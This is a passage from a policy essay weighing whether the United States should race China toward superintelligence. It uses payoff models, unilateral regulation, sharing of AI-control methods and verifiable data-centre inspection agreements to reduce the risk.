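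The worked example shows how much this dispute matters. If second place is only slightly worse than a shared race, with a payoff of 1.5, restraint is better whenever *p* is above 1/3. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that second place is fatal, with a payoff of −10, the average payoff for restraining alone falls to 0.35, and restraint is better only when *p* is above 62 per cent. Sceptics therefore have to show that a decisive advantage is very unlikely, not just unlikely, or that racing would do little to prevent it.

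If the advantage of winning would be decisive, people who argue for racing have to answer Katzke and Futerman's warnings about war and loss of control. If it would not be decisive, coming second is not fatal, and it is much harder to argue that China's intentions don't matter.

### What the United States could do alone

Much of the race is between American companies. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, notes that when people say "if we don't build it, then they will", "they" could be DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI as well as China.

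Unlike two states, though, American companies have a government above them. Congress could hold them all to the same safety rules, so none would have to trust the others to slow down. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, going from five hostile teams to two cuts the chance of disaster from 70 to 25 per cent if nobody knows anyone's capability. Merging companies would reduce the number of teams, but it would also give more power to the people Katzke and Futerman worry about. Common rules avoid that problem, and they don't depend on knowing China's intentions as long as the delay they cause is shorter than the American lead.

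Jervis's argument explains how Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of an American lead to work on safety could work. A country that can survive being cheated doesn't have to choose at the same time as its rival, so it can hold back, see what the rival does and then respond.

How long a government can pause depends on how well it can measure its lead over China. A cautious government would plan around the lowest estimate, two months, and subtract the time it needs to notice China catching up and to restart its own work. That might leave a few weeks. The pause could be longer if Chinese laboratories, as followers, slowed down too, but it would have to be shorter if China had strong models it hadn't released.

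Rendall and colleagues doubt that Aschenbrenner's plan would work. It requires China not to attack while America pulls ahead, and then either to accept American safety rules or to let America overthrow its government without intolerable losses. It also requires an American government that wants to use its lead to improve safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. Katzke and Futerman's argument adds the problem that a lead comfortable enough to allow extra safety work also gives the rival more reason to attack. The rival has less reason to attack while it still expects to win, but a race that close leaves no time for that work.

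Some measures would help whether or not China is racing. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods for controlling AI. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing would be less attractive if the methods also made Chinese models more capable.

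Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it. If that worked, second place would be less dangerous, and American restraint would be justified at a lower *p*. But better defences against another country's weapons might do little against an AI system that had escaped its makers' control.

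### Inspection instead of trust

An agreement that each side can check would reduce the need to guess at the other's intentions. Suppose each side has an 80 per cent chance of catching the other racing in secret early enough to start racing on equal terms. If it does, both sides get 2, the payoff for a shared race.

| Payoffs | *p* needed without inspection | *p* needed with inspection |
|---|---|---|
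| The original example | Above 67% | Above 18% |
| Restraining alone pays −10 | Above 92% | Above 57% |
| Racing alone pays 5 | No *p* is high enough | Above 22% |

Inspection makes the greatest difference in the last row, the Prisoner's Dilemma. A country that cheats gets 5 only one time in five and 2 the rest of the time. Its average of 2.6 is less than the 4 it would get by keeping the agreement, so the better choice now depends on what the other side does. Each government only has to believe that it would probably see a violation in time, not that the other is well-meaning.

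Jervis thought that even perfect inspection couldn't guarantee a rival's future intentions, but could give warning of coming dangers. He also suggested breaking a large agreement into small steps, so that no single betrayal does much harm. The United States and China could, for instance, agree not to train models above a certain size for three months, inspect each other's data centres and then decide whether to renew. A country that was cheated would fall behind by only a few months, though that could still be serious if a few months were enough to decide the contest.

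One obstacle is that inspectors may learn too much. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because of a trade-off between openness and security. Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a country is complying, but not so much that they learn how to attack it. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found that this balance is easiest to strike when a technology's military and civilian versions look different and the technology is not yet used throughout the economy and the armed forces.

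AI in general fails both tests. Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would pass them, because it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and nobody would yet be using the result. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could provide further checks. Countries could also separate their largest training sites from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors would learn less about the armed forces.

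Katzke and Futerman are probably too optimistic about telling AI projects apart. Satellite images can show a large data centre but not whether it is answering customers' questions or training a more powerful model, so inspectors would need access to the site or its chips. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or if better algorithms made training much cheaper. Rendall and colleagues expect algorithms to improve until superintelligence is possible on widely available hardware. Data centre inspections may therefore work for some years and then stop working.

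Armstrong and colleagues' result about information is a reason to limit what inspectors report. If they report exactly how close each side is to superintelligence and the agreement then collapses, the two sides may race more recklessly than if they had known less. It would be safer for inspectors to report only whether a country has kept to the agreed limit, which would also reveal fewer military secrets.

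Katzke and Futerman consider political will a greater obstacle than technology. Chinese or American leaders might refuse to let inspectors into their data centres. Washington could test China's willingness by proposing a specific, reciprocal inspection, instead of inferring it from plans and speeches. A refusal would not prove that China was racing, since a government may have military secrets to protect. If China accepted, that would be more informative than any statement of intent, because inspectors could start checking what it was doing.
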